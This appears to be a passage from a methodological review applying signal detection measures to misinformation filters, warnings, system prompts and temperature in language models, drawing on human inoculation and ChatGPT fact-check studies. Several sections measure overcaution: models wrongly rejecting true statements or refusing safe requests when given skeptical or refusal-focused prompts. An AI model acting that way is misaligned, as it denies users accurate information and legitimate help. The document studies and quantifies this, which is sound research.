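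Another possibility is that people learn to spot manipulation, which isn't the same as falsehood. In many of the game experiments, each false item illustrated a technique the game had just taught, so players could improve on these items and still do no better on a calmly worded falsehood. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an inoculation message about emotional language in five experiments. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, the message helped people recognize emotional manipulation but not tell true content from false. People did get better at telling true from false when an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is true, came before the inoculation video.

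Some inoculation researchers have since added feedback exercises to the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek, Maertens and van der Linden, report that players discern misinformation better if they also do these exercises.

### When people see a language model's fact checks

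Participants in the inoculation experiments had to rely on their own judgment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) also gave some people a language model's judgment. They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact check below each one, and some could click to see it. In each condition, one group said which headlines they believed and another said which they would share.

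ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other 2. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. The 90% detection rate is not enough to judge how well the model tells true from false, because that also depends on how "unsure" answers are counted. With the usual correction for small counts, d′ is about 2.0 if they count as acceptances and about 1.0 if they count as rejections, since the model then rejects 17 of the 20 true headlines.

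The fact checks didn't improve discernment, which DeVerna and colleagues measured as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every check than among those who saw none (95% interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher). Belief in the 4 true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points (95% interval 6.9 to 18.7), while belief in the 2 false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over the 20 headlines of each kind, these six account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Six headlines are too few for a precise estimate, but the fall in belief in the mislabeled true ones was large.

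The fact checks also made people 11 points more willing to share the 3 true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled true, but almost 10 points more willing to share the 2 false ones on which its verdict was uncertain.

Before their study appeared in PNAS in December 2024, DeVerna and colleagues honored a request from reviewers to add a group that saw fact checks written by people. Discernment in this group was 18 points higher than in the control group, mostly because people believed 16 points more of the true headlines. General skepticism would have lowered that belief. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because the added group took part a year after the others, and the human checks opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable.

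DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that the version of ChatGPT tested in the study is now outdated. A model that can look up recent news would probably be unsure about far fewer true headlines, but readers might well believe it when it wrongly called one false.

### What a filter study needs

The trouble with these experiments suggests what to ask of a test on language models.

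- The true statements should match the false ones in topic, style and familiarity. The headlines about Brexit and the border wall could hardly register a rise in suspicion, however large it was.
- The experimenter should report both error rates, with and without the filter, on the same statements. The gap between the two rates isn't enough. In the example with a d′ of 2, the gap grows from 56 to 64 points although discrimination stays the same. The discernment score that DeVerna and colleagues used has this weakness too.
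- The filter has to do better than the unfiltered model with its cutoff moved to give the same false-rejection rate. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe how neglect of this point misled research on police lineups. Witnesses who saw people one at a time made fewer correct identifications than witnesses who saw everyone together, but the drop in mistaken ones was larger, and researchers took this as proof of a better method. When Mickes and colleagues drew ROC curves in 2012, showing everyone together came out ahead.
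- If the filter adds text to the prompt, a placebo prompt of the same length should show what added text does by itself. Tetris served this purpose for the games. In one experiment the Tetris players also became more suspicious after 13 weeks and repeated testing, which no game about fake news could have caused. Language models can shift for equally irrelevant reasons, as they did when Suzgun and colleagues put "I believe that" in front of each statement.
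- Some of the test should use topics and generators (the people or models that write the falsehoods) that played no part in developing the filter. Otherwise the filter may have learned one generator's habits, such as the vague phrases that Kanaan and colleagues found in model-written misinformation.
- Some of the true statements should sound false. A model that has become more suspicious will go wrong on surprising truths first, and an easy test set may contain none.
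- Both rates need confidence intervals. This matters most when a filter seems to have no cost.

### Why "no significant rise" is weak evidence

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 true statements without the filter and a different 100 with it, and the model wrongly rejects 5 each time. The experimenter has found no significant rise in false rejections. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the filter may have more than doubled the false-rejection rate. In the queue of 9,500 true claims described earlier, a 6-point rise would mean 570 more wrong rejections.

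The test would also be likely to miss a real problem. If the filter raised the rate from 5% to 10%, a standard significance test on samples of this size would fail to detect the rise almost three times in four, and a smaller experiment would miss it even more often.

A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring the experimenter to show that any harm is small. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest acceptable rise in false rejections. The filter passes only if the confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below the margin, so a filter tested in a small, noisy experiment will usually fail.

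For a false-rejection rate p and a margin m, the number of true statements needed in each arm (with the filter and without it) is approximately

n = [z(0.975) + z(0.80)]² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The 0.975 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a filter whose true rise equals the margin. The 0.80 gives an 80% chance of passing a filter that changes nothing. With a 5% false-rejection rate and a margin of 2 points,

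n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

A margin of 1 point would require four times as many, about 7,450 in each arm. Even a margin of 2 points may be too wide for some uses, since it allows 190 more wrong rejections in the queue of 9,500.

These numbers assume that each arm judges different statements. Language models make a better design easy, because an experimenter can give the same statements to the model with and without the filter. Statements that are hard for the model are then hard in both arms, and only those on which it changes its verdict affect the estimated difference. If s is the share of true statements whose verdict changes in either direction, and the filter has no net effect, then

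n = [z(0.975) + z(0.80)]² × s / m²

Suppose the model rejects 5% of the true statements in each arm, and four-fifths of these are the same statements. Then 1% of the true statements change from accepted to rejected and another 1% change the other way, so s is 2% and n is about 390. KaBLE's 500 true statements would be enough. Without pairing, 500 in each arm would support a margin of only about 4 points. The figure of 390 is rough because only about eight verdicts would change. Pairing also helps less when the rejections overlap less. If the two arms rejected unrelated sets of statements, s would be 9.5% and n would be back at 1,860.

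A filter can pass an equivalence test, which checks that a change in either direction is smaller than a set margin, and still do some harm. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used this test on people's judgments of true statements supporting climate action, and the inoculation passed (p = 0.005). The data ruled out a large harm, but the 90% interval for the effect ran from −0.19 to 0.01, almost entirely on the side of worse judgments, which suggests a small one.

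Failing isn't always fatal either, as the earlier example of filters in series showed.

### Three errors from seven "paranoid" models

Drawing conclusions from a few mistakes can also make a model seem more distrustful than it is. In an informal post from 2026, the writer gave seven models the same 20 true and 20 false statements. The models made three mistakes in 280 judgments, all rejections of true statements, and the writer called them "paranoid".

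Together, the models got 3 of 140 judgments wrong on true statements and 0 of 140 on false ones. If errors were equally likely on both kinds, all three would fall on the same kind about a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. Fisher's exact test, which makes this calculation for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.25. Even five errors, all on true statements, would have given p ≈ 0.06.

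The error rates are just as uncertain. The 95% interval is about 0.4% to 6.1% for true statements and 0% to 2.6% for false ones, so the models may have leaned toward rejecting statements, toward accepting them, or neither. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 140 judgments as independent, though the judgments concern only 20 statements. One ambiguous statement could have misled several models and caused all three errors.

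The statements were also too easy to reveal much about the models' criterion. Almost 99% of the answers were correct, so hardly any statement can have been close to the cutoff, and a model could have become considerably more suspicious without changing its answers. The writer would have needed many more statements, including true ones that sound false, rather than more models.

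## Warnings and skeptical instructions

The simplest filter is a sentence in the prompt, such as a warning that some of what follows may be false. A general warning doesn't indicate which statements are false, so it can help the model tell true claims from false ones only if the model has relevant information it wasn't already using. A warning can much more easily shift the model's criterion, so that it rejects more claims of both kinds.

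### Tests with only false statements

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave six models multiple-choice questions, each with a short document arguing for a wrong answer. One question asked which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the document argued for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the document's answer on questions it could answer without the document.

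They then instructed the models to answer from their own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. This instruction went in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's messages. On one of the three question sets, it cut GPT-4o's rate of switching by 69.1% and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%. The paper's text describes these reductions as percentage points, but its formula defines them as relative changes, and GPT-4o's rate can't have fallen 69 points because it never exceeded 56%. Averaged over three ways of presenting the document, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 44% to roughly 14%, and GPT-4o mini's from about 75% to 60%. The rates for four smaller open-weight models barely changed.

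The test used only misleading documents and counted only questions the model could already answer, so a model that ignored every document would have scored perfectly. But people usually supply documents because they want the model to use them, and Llama-3-8B got 38% of the questions in this set wrong without one. The test did not include correct documents for questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If the warning also made GPT-4o dismiss such documents, it may only have shifted the criterion, making the model more likely to reject any document, whether true or false.

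*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 popular myths, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. Given the bare statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths as true, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In the human results used for comparison, people believed more than half. The researchers also put "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" in front of each myth. In general, the models accepted the fewest myths with the skeptical wording and the most with the believing wording.

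This test has no true statements either, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have had a myth belief of 0%. The two wordings also express opposite user opinions, and the answers moved toward whichever opinion was expressed. Agreeing with the user would have this effect, even without closer scrutiny of the myths. The shift isn't always toward the user's opinion, since "I believe that" had the opposite effect on KaBLE. Testing whether the skeptical wording improves judgment would require true psychology findings that sound like myths.

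A test with only false statements can still show that a warning doesn't help a model reject more of them. The smaller models in Han and colleagues' test adopted the wrong answers about as often with the warning as without it, so the warning gave them little protection against these documents. GPT-4o's behavior changed a lot, but a test without true statements can't show whether the change was an improvement.

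### Warnings tested on genuine and generated texts

Kanaan and colleagues included true texts and a placebo. Three models, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, rated the credibility of 250 generated and 250 genuine texts on a scale from 1 to 7. The genuine texts restated guidance from public agencies. The generated texts came from requests for misinformation, but according to the audit described earlier, those requests had mostly produced true text, so discrimination here means telling generated texts from genuine ones.

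Each model rated the texts under eleven configurations, one with nothing added and ten with some text placed before the rating:

- A forewarning, such as "False polling claims can spread rapidly by mimicking official communications."
- An unrelated message, which served as a placebo prompt.
- A general instruction to be skeptical.
- The forewarning with example falsehoods. These came from fact-checkers, from generated texts that GPT-4o-mini had accepted as believable and shareable, or from generated texts that it had rejected.
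- A full prebunk with a forewarning, a weakened example and a refutation. GPT-4o-mini wrote three versions, one without source examples, one from fact-checked examples and one from generated ones.
- Examples that closely resembled the test texts, as a check on what such overlap does to the scores.

The table gives the mean ratings of genuine texts, followed by those of generated texts.

| Added text | Gemma | LLaMA | GPT-OSS |
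|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.55 / 5.94 | 5.64 / 5.25 | 6.43 / 5.80 |
| Forewarning | 6.60 / 5.77 | 5.72 / 5.24 | 6.20 / 5.38 |
| Unrelated message | 6.25 / 5.75 | 5.69 / 5.25 | 6.28 / 5.62 |
| Skeptical instruction | 6.52 / 5.84 | 5.82 / 5.40 | 5.82 / 4.45 |
| Fact-checked examples | 6.62 / 5.86 | 5.78 / 5.41 | 6.27 / 5.68 |
| Rejected generated examples | 6.18 / 5.64 | 5.74 / 5.30 | 6.26 / 5.43 |
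| Accepted generated examples | 6.19 / 5.70 | 5.70 / 5.26 | 6.26 / 5.45 |
| Full prebunk, no source examples | 6.56 / 5.86 | 5.78 / 5.52 | 6.36 / 5.70 |
| Full prebunk, fact-checked | 6.52 / 5.83 | 5.73 / 5.48 | 6.30 / 5.67 |
| Full prebunk, generated | 6.53 / 5.91 | 5.73 / 5.52 | 6.32 / 5.70 |
| Examples resembling the test | 6.32 / 5.74 | 5.76 / 5.15 | 6.27 / 5.24 |

For seven of the configurations, Kanaan and colleagues also report the AUC and the change in criterion from the model's own baseline. The next table keeps their sign convention for the criterion, which is the reverse of the one used so far, so a positive change means the model became more skeptical.

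| Added text | Gemma AUC | Change in c | LLaMA AUC | Change in c | GPT-OSS AUC | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | – | 0.672 | – | 0.726 | – |
| Forewarning | 0.816 | +0.09 | 0.713 | +0.14 | 0.750 | +0.35 |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 | +0.14 | 0.671 | +0.28 | 0.710 | +0.37 |
| Skeptical instruction | 0.789 | 0.00 | 0.672 | −0.04 | 0.821 | +1.36 |
| Fact-checked examples | 0.827 | −0.02 | 0.675 | −0.28 | 0.707 | +0.04 |
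| Rejected generated examples | 0.685 | +0.23 | 0.667 | +0.33 | 0.759 | +0.34 |
| Accepted generated examples | 0.683 | +0.12 | 0.674 | +0.31 | 0.759 | +0.38 |

On Gemma, the unrelated message lowered the ratings of generated texts by 0.19 and those of genuine texts by 0.30, and the AUC dropped from 0.755 to 0.679. An experimenter who had tested only generated texts might have concluded that the message helped the model detect misinformation.

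With accepted generated examples, Gemma's AUC was 0.072 below its baseline, but the placebo, an unrelated message, lowered it just as much. The examples may therefore have hurt only in the way that any irrelevant text would. Some of them were also uninformative. One "misinformation" example was a report that transit agencies were adding buses to polling places on election day, which has no visible flaw.

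Fact-checked examples, such as a hoax claiming that the White House had grounded all flights, raised Gemma's AUC by 0.072, and the forewarning alone raised it by 0.061. Neither lowered the average rating of genuine texts. The fact-checked examples also made the prompt longer, so added length alone can't explain why the placebo lowered Gemma's AUC.

LLaMA shows general skepticism most clearly. The unrelated message and both kinds of generated example each shifted its criterion toward skepticism by 0.28 to 0.33, while its AUC changed by no more than 0.005. The unrelated message therefore accounts for most of the shift seen with the generated examples.

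Yet LLaMA's average ratings did not fall under any of these three additions. The claim that LLaMA became more skeptical may depend on the choice of cutoff, because a criterion describes only one cutoff, and Kanaan and colleagues don't state where they put it on the seven-point scale. If half of a model's 6s became 5s and the other half became 7s, the mean would stay the same, but the model would appear more skeptical with a cutoff between 5 and 6 and less skeptical with a cutoff between 6 and 7.

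Some additions made LLaMA more likely to accept texts. Fact-checked examples shifted its criterion 0.28 toward acceptance, and the full prebunks raised its ratings of generated texts by 0.23 to 0.27, more than they raised its ratings of genuine ones. The refutation in the prebunks may explain the higher ratings, because it named warning signs such as vague, urgent or manipulative language. Many of the generated texts read like calm institutional announcements, and a model given a list of warning signs may rate a text higher when it shows few of them.

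### A real gain with a large cost

The plain skeptical instruction on GPT-OSS produced the largest gain in AUC, 0.094. It also produced by far the largest shift in criterion, 1.36, and lowered the credibility of genuine texts by 0.61 points.

For a rough estimate of the effect on screening, suppose that the ratings of genuine and generated texts follow bell curves of equal width, and that GPT-OSS without the instruction rejects 5% of genuine texts. An AUC of 0.726 then implies that it rejects about 21% of generated ones. With the instruction, the two rates rise to about 30% and 79%. If the cutoff were instead lowered without the instruction until the model rejected 30% of genuine texts, it would reject only about 63% of generated ones, so the instruction does help the model distinguish the two. But a user who simply added it to the prompt would wrongly reject six times as many genuine texts.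 To keep the improvement without the extra wrong rejections, the user would have to reset the cutoff based on the new ratings.

These differences in AUC are close to the smallest that can be detected with 250 texts of each kind. By a standard formula, the difference between two AUCs of this size has a 95% margin of about 0.06 if the two sets of ratings are independent. The margin is probably somewhat narrower here because the same texts were rated each time. Even so, LLaMA's rise of 0.041 with the forewarning could easily be noise, and Gemma's rise of 0.061 is borderline. Kanaan and colleagues marked a change as notable when its interval excluded the baseline AUC, which treats the baseline as known exactly. They advise caution with results near the threshold. They made eighteen such comparisons, so about one would stand out by chance even under a stricter test.

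Examples that GPT-4o-mini had rejected separated the two kinds of text at least as well as those it had accepted, and examples from the wrong topic often did as well as examples from the right one. But compared with ordinary generated examples, those that closely resembled the test texts widened the gap from 0.44 to 0.61 on LLaMA and from 0.81 to 1.03 on GPT-OSS. An experimenter who let examples and test items overlap could therefore mistake recognition of familiar wording for better judgment.

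### Why an instruction helps one model and not another

Han and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4o models responded to the warning because they follow system prompts more strictly than the open models do. The models' responses to the skeptical instruction in the credibility experiment fit this explanation. GPT-OSS lowered its ratings sharply, Gemma lowered them slightly, and LLaMA raised its ratings of both kinds of text.

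But a model can obey an instruction to be skeptical by rejecting everything, so it also needs enough knowledge to tell true claims from false ones. In Han and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B answered 62% of the questions correctly without a document. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it lacked the answer, about a fifth of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge couldn't protect those guesses.

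The rating scale may also explain part of the difference. Without any added text, Gemma and GPT-OSS gave genuine texts average ratings of 6.55 and 6.43 out of 7, so many texts must have shared the top ratings. The AUC counts a tie as half a success. A prompt that makes the model use more of the scale can break these ties and raise the AUC, even if the model could already tell the texts apart internally. Someone who sees only the ratings would still benefit. A finer score, such as the one Laubrock used, would help show whether the instruction changed the model's underlying ranking or only made the ratings reflect it better.

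No one has directly tested any of these explanations, and three models are too few to choose between them. A forewarning is the only addition that raised the AUC on all three, by 0.061, 0.041 and 0.024, but the last two gains are small enough to be noise.

### What a mostly true "false" class can show

The texts labeled genuine really were genuine, so the experiment still gives usable evidence about whether a warning lowers trust in sound public guidance. It shows that irrelevant text can lower a model's trust in such guidance. A forewarning lowered GPT-OSS's trust score for it by 0.23 points but did not lower Gemma's or LLaMA's.

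The evidence of benefits is much weaker. If 76% of the 250 generated test texts were true, as in the audited sample, a judge that rated all true texts equally high and all others equally low would have an AUC of only 0.24 + 0.76/2 = 0.62. All three models scored higher than that before any warning, so they were probably responding to something besides truth, such as the style of agency guidance. A warning that raises the AUC further may only strengthen that response.

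The models did much better with claims that fact-checkers had found false. Kanaan and colleagues collected 490 of these and 466 credible news items, all published since September 2024. LLaMA rated the news 2.18 points higher than the false claims and Gemma 2.09, compared with gaps of 0.38 and 0.61 on the generated texts. Removing claims with quotations, phrases such as "Says X" or the names of American politicians hardly changed the result. The models may still have seen some of the claims or their rebuttals in training, but the gap could also be larger partly because these claims were false.

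The eleven configurations were not tried on that archive. Kanaan and colleagues later wrote a set of deliberately false notices. On these, a forewarning and two prebunks each raised the AUC in all five models tested, by 0.02 to 0.20. This is better evidence that a warning can help models tell true claims from false ones. But some of the notices resembled familiar scams, so a warning about fraud may have helped the models recognize scam-like requests more than false facts.

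### Warnings about false assumptions

Two projects on false presuppositions use claims that are more clearly false, and include questions without false presuppositions as controls. In one question written for *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a person has heard that their mother, who has advanced lymphoma, will get no treatment, and asks what to expect. A good answer would correct the assumption, because even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. In the first version of the test, the best of seven models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27% of the 585 false assumptions.

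The project page for *Cancer-Myth* reports a later trial of precautionary prompts automatically tuned for better scores. The prompts raised accuracy on the false assumptions to 80%. But the models also claimed to find false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a relative 10%.

Rates of 80% and 41% correspond to a d′ of about 1.07. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the unprompted model objected to sound questions. A model that corrected 27% of the false assumptions and wrongly challenged just under 5% of the sound questions would already have the same d′. Zhu and colleagues also kept only questions that a model had failed. Because answers vary between attempts, a retry would improve some of them even with the same prompt.

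*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared a range of methods on Cancer-Myth and three other question sets. Some methods were plain instructions. One told the model to check the question for factual errors first and reject it if it found any. Another asked the model whether the question contained a false assumption, then used its verdict to write the answer. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5, both for correcting false assumptions and for leaving true ones alone.

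In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on questions with true ones. Asking the question with no added instructions gave the best results when the assumptions were true and poor results when they were false. Shifting the model's threshold for rejecting claims would produce this pattern, but the graded scores don't provide the curve needed to confirm that explanation.

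Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the step in which a model judges each assumption. They gave models assumptions already labeled true or false and asked for a one-word verdict. The table shows the results for 300 false and 300 true assumptions from Syn-QA², when the models had no outside evidence. Syn-QA² takes facts from a knowledge base and makes false versions by swapping names. For example, one question with a false assumption asks when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates, and c follows the original convention, in which negative values mean a lean toward rejecting.

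| Model | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 26.0% | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 77.3% | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 74.0% | 0.78 | −1.04 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 96.3% | 85.0% | 0.75 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98.0% | 91.0% | 0.71 | −1.70 |

Gemma-4-E4B rejects more false assumptions than any other model in the table, but it also has the lowest d′ because it rejects almost everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they cannot prove. The one-word answer format encourages this, since a model that doesn't recognize an obscure fact has no way to answer "cannot tell".

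Gemini did much worse on the cancer questions, where it rejected 93% of the false assumptions and 67% of the true ones. With reasoning switched on, the rates rose to 98% and 78%. This raised d′ somewhat, from 1.03 to 1.27, but the increase depends on only five more correct rejections among 100 false assumptions, and Gemini also wrongly rejected 13 more of the 116 true ones. On Syn-QA², reasoning made almost no difference.

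Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate how often real questions contain a false assumption. About 13 did, though with so small a sample the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%. When they weighted their scores by this share, simply asking the question scored best on all four test sets. At 13%, a method that gains one point on questions with false assumptions must lose less than 0.15 points on the others to raise the weighted score. This calculation values a point equally on both kinds of question, which may be wrong when, for example, a cancer patient is about to give up treatment because of a myth.

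## Changing the system prompt or the temperature

The tests of warnings used only a few prompts each, so their results may depend on the wording of those prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts and tried them on 13 models, which gives a better idea of what prompts do in general. They tested whether models refuse unsafe requests, not whether they reject false statements, so a hit is a refused unsafe request and a false alarm is a refused safe one.

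### Seventy-two prompts

The 72 system prompts fall into eight families with different priorities. For example, Answer prompts prioritize direct help, Refuse prompts prioritize preventing harm, and Evidence prompts instruct the model to answer only when the evidence supports it. Each family has three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. One vague Evidence prompt is "Do not guess when important information is missing." The explicit version adds what to do instead, such as asking a question, and the most detailed version also covers doubtful cases.

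Each model received the same requests under every prompt. Ten open-weight models received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each.

The table shows how strongly each factor affected d′ and c, measured by partial η². Partial η² is the variation that a factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

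| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, and the prompt affected c more than d′. All 13 models refused more readily with Refuse prompts (average c of 0.302) than with Answer prompts (0.553). More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 for the vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed. The accompanying rise in d′, from 2.36 to 2.41, could easily be chance. Many of the most detailed prompts recommend asking a question or giving partial help in doubtful cases, yet they still made refusals more common. Laubrock's attempts to bias models' answers also mainly changed the criterion.

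A model with the Answer prompts' average d′ and c would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 3.7% of safe ones. Lowering its criterion to the Refuse prompts' average would raise these rates to 82% and 6.3%. Lowering its d′ from 2.46 to the Evidence prompts' 2.25 instead, with c unchanged, would give 72% and 4.7%. The prompts therefore affected discrimination less than they affected the criterion, but a user might still notice the effect on discrimination.

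The pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth analyzed the ten open-weight models alone, and again when they used only the 28 requests that all 13 models received. Only 8 of those 28 were unsafe, which is too few to rank the frontier models by d′.

### Why the Evidence prompts scored lower

The Evidence prompts had a lower d′ than the Answer prompts (p = 0.003), one of the few clear differences between families. The scoring may explain this, rather than any harm to a model's judgment from being asked to stick to the evidence. Clarifying questions counted as non-refusals, so a model that responds to an unsafe request with "What do you need this for?" has missed it, even if it gives no help. The Evidence prompts encourage such questions, as do the Clarify prompts, which raised the share of responses that were clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Gupta and Tanwisuth report a significantly lower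 d′ than the Answer prompts for only these two families.

A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses without seeing the requests. When a person relabeled 105 of the responses, the labels matched 69% of the time. Most disagreements were about partial help, which also counts as a non-refusal.

The results give some reason to expect that a skeptical system prompt will change how readily a model rejects statements more than how well it tells true ones from false ones. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to judging whether statements are true, because the tasks differ. A request for bomb-making instructions is visibly unsafe, whereas the sentence "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994" contains no sign that it is false. Developers also train models to refuse unsafe requests. And the Evidence prompts concern whether the model has enough information to answer, not whether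 a claim is true.

The main analysis also left out the condition with no system prompt, so it can't show whether any of the prompts worked better than having none.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score ℓ, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

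p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

At a low temperature the model almost always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature makes it pick other tokens more often but never changes how the tokens rank by probability.

Suppose a model gives a one-word verdict, and it scores "False" two units above "True" for every false statement and two units below it for every true one. At a temperature of 1, it rejects 88% of false statements and 12% of true ones. At a temperature of 2, it rejects 73% and 27%, so d′ falls from 2.36 to 1.23 while c stays at 0. The lower d′ comes entirely from choosing the word at random, since the scores still separate the two kinds of statement perfectly. Reading the scores directly avoids this loss.

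Cacioli studied the harder case in which models write their own answers. Psychologists can shift a person's criterion by changing the rewards for different kinds of error, and he tested whether changing the temperature does the same to a model. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in all. He used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the evidence score, and the AUC measured how well this score separated a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

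The AUC rose with temperature for all three models on both sets of questions, by 0.071 to 0.146 over the full range. The criterion shifted too, but that shift alone would have left the AUC unchanged. The answers also got worse as the temperature rose. On the trivia questions, the AUC of the raw Llama-3-8B model rose from 0.751 to 0.857, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

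Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of scores, not to better knowledge. Part of the reason may be that random word choice produces wrong answers to which the model assigns a low probability, and these are easy to flag. Another of his results fits this explanation. The scores of the reference answers were almost impossible to tell apart from those of the models' own wrong answers, but discrimination rose to between 1.7 and 3.4, on a scale comparable to d′, when he replaced the models' mistakes with wrong answers drawn at random.

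So AUC can rise because the mistakes are easier to detect as well as because the model's judgment is better, which is another reason to test a filter on unchanged statements. The random wrong answers are also a reason to be cautious about synthetic falsehoods, since a falsehood that a model would never have produced may be much easier for it to reject than one of its own.

The absolute numbers are rough. In a manual check, the automatic scoring had marked 30% of correct answers as wrong, often because the list of accepted answers was incomplete.

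### When the two distributions have different widths

Cacioli's data also show why a single pair of error rates can mislead when the two bell curves differ in width. To compare the widths, an experimenter can plot a z-ROC, which is z(H) against z(FA) for many cutoffs. If both distributions are bell curves, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for noise items (here, true statements) divided by the standard deviation for signal items (false statements), so equal widths give a slope of 1.

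Cacioli found slopes of about 0.52 to 0.84. He treated correct answers as the signal, so these slopes mean that scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. He attributes this to models knowing some correct answers well and others only barely. This report treats false statements as the signal. Treating wrong answers that way in Cacioli's data turns the slopes into their reciprocals, about 1.2 to 1.9. The models were scoring their own answers, so judgments of other people's statements may have different slopes.

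Take the model from the first worked example, which rejects 70% of false statements and 10% of true ones, but suppose the evidence for false statements is only 0.6 times as spread out as the evidence for true ones. The slope is then 1/0.6, or 1.67. Now add a filter that does nothing but lower the cutoff until the model rejects 22% of true statements. Along the line,

z(H) = 0.52 + 1.67 × (−0.77 + 1.28) ≈ 1.37

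which is a true-rejection rate of 91.5%.

| | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ | AUC | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.91 | 1.94 |
| Cutoff lowered | 91.5% | 22% | 2.15 | 0.91 | 1.94 |

The filter seems to have raised d′ by 0.34, although the two distributions haven't moved. If the evidence were more spread out for false statements than for true ones, with a slope of 0.6, the same drop in the cutoff would seem to lower d′ to 1.60. Filter A performed the same as a lower cutoff when the widths were equal, but with a slope of 1.67 it performs worse, because the lower cutoff alone would reject 91.5% of false statements, compared with Filter A's 85%.

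Gupta and Tanwisuth recorded only refusals and non-refusals, and they assumed equal widths. Their Answer prompts had the highest average criterion of any family. If the slope were 0.6, moving from that criterion to the lowest family average would by itself reduce d′ by about 0.13. Unequal widths could therefore explain some of the 0.21 gap between Answer and Evidence prompts, but probably not all of it.

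### Measures that hold up better

The remedy is to collect graded ratings or scores and compare whole ROC curves, or the true-rejection rates at a matched false-rejection rate. The last column of the table shows d_a, which adjusts d′ for the slope s:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. (Cacioli's paper attaches s to z(H) instead, which would be correct if s were the inverse of the slope.) Calculating d_a requires the slope, so the experimenter has to measure at least two points on the curve, and preferably many more.

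AUC needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but a change in criterion can still affect it when the rating scale is coarse. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments comparing two conditions that differed only in bias. A sound measure should produce a significant difference in discrimination in about 5% of such experiments. The common measures, including d′ and an AUC computed without assuming bell curves, produced one too often, while d_a stayed close to 5% in almost all circumstances.

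Researchers usually compute such an AUC by joining the measured points with straight lines, which cut off part of the area under a curved ROC. How much they cut off depends on where the points lie. With a single point, the area is (1 + H − FA)/2, the same as balanced accuracy. In the example above, it would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 when the cutoff moved, though the true area is 0.91 both times. The seven-point credibility ratings from the previous section might have a milder version of this problem, since Gemma and GPT-OSS rated most genuine texts near the top of the scale. A continuous score, such as a difference in log-probabilities, gives so many points that the lost area hardly matters.

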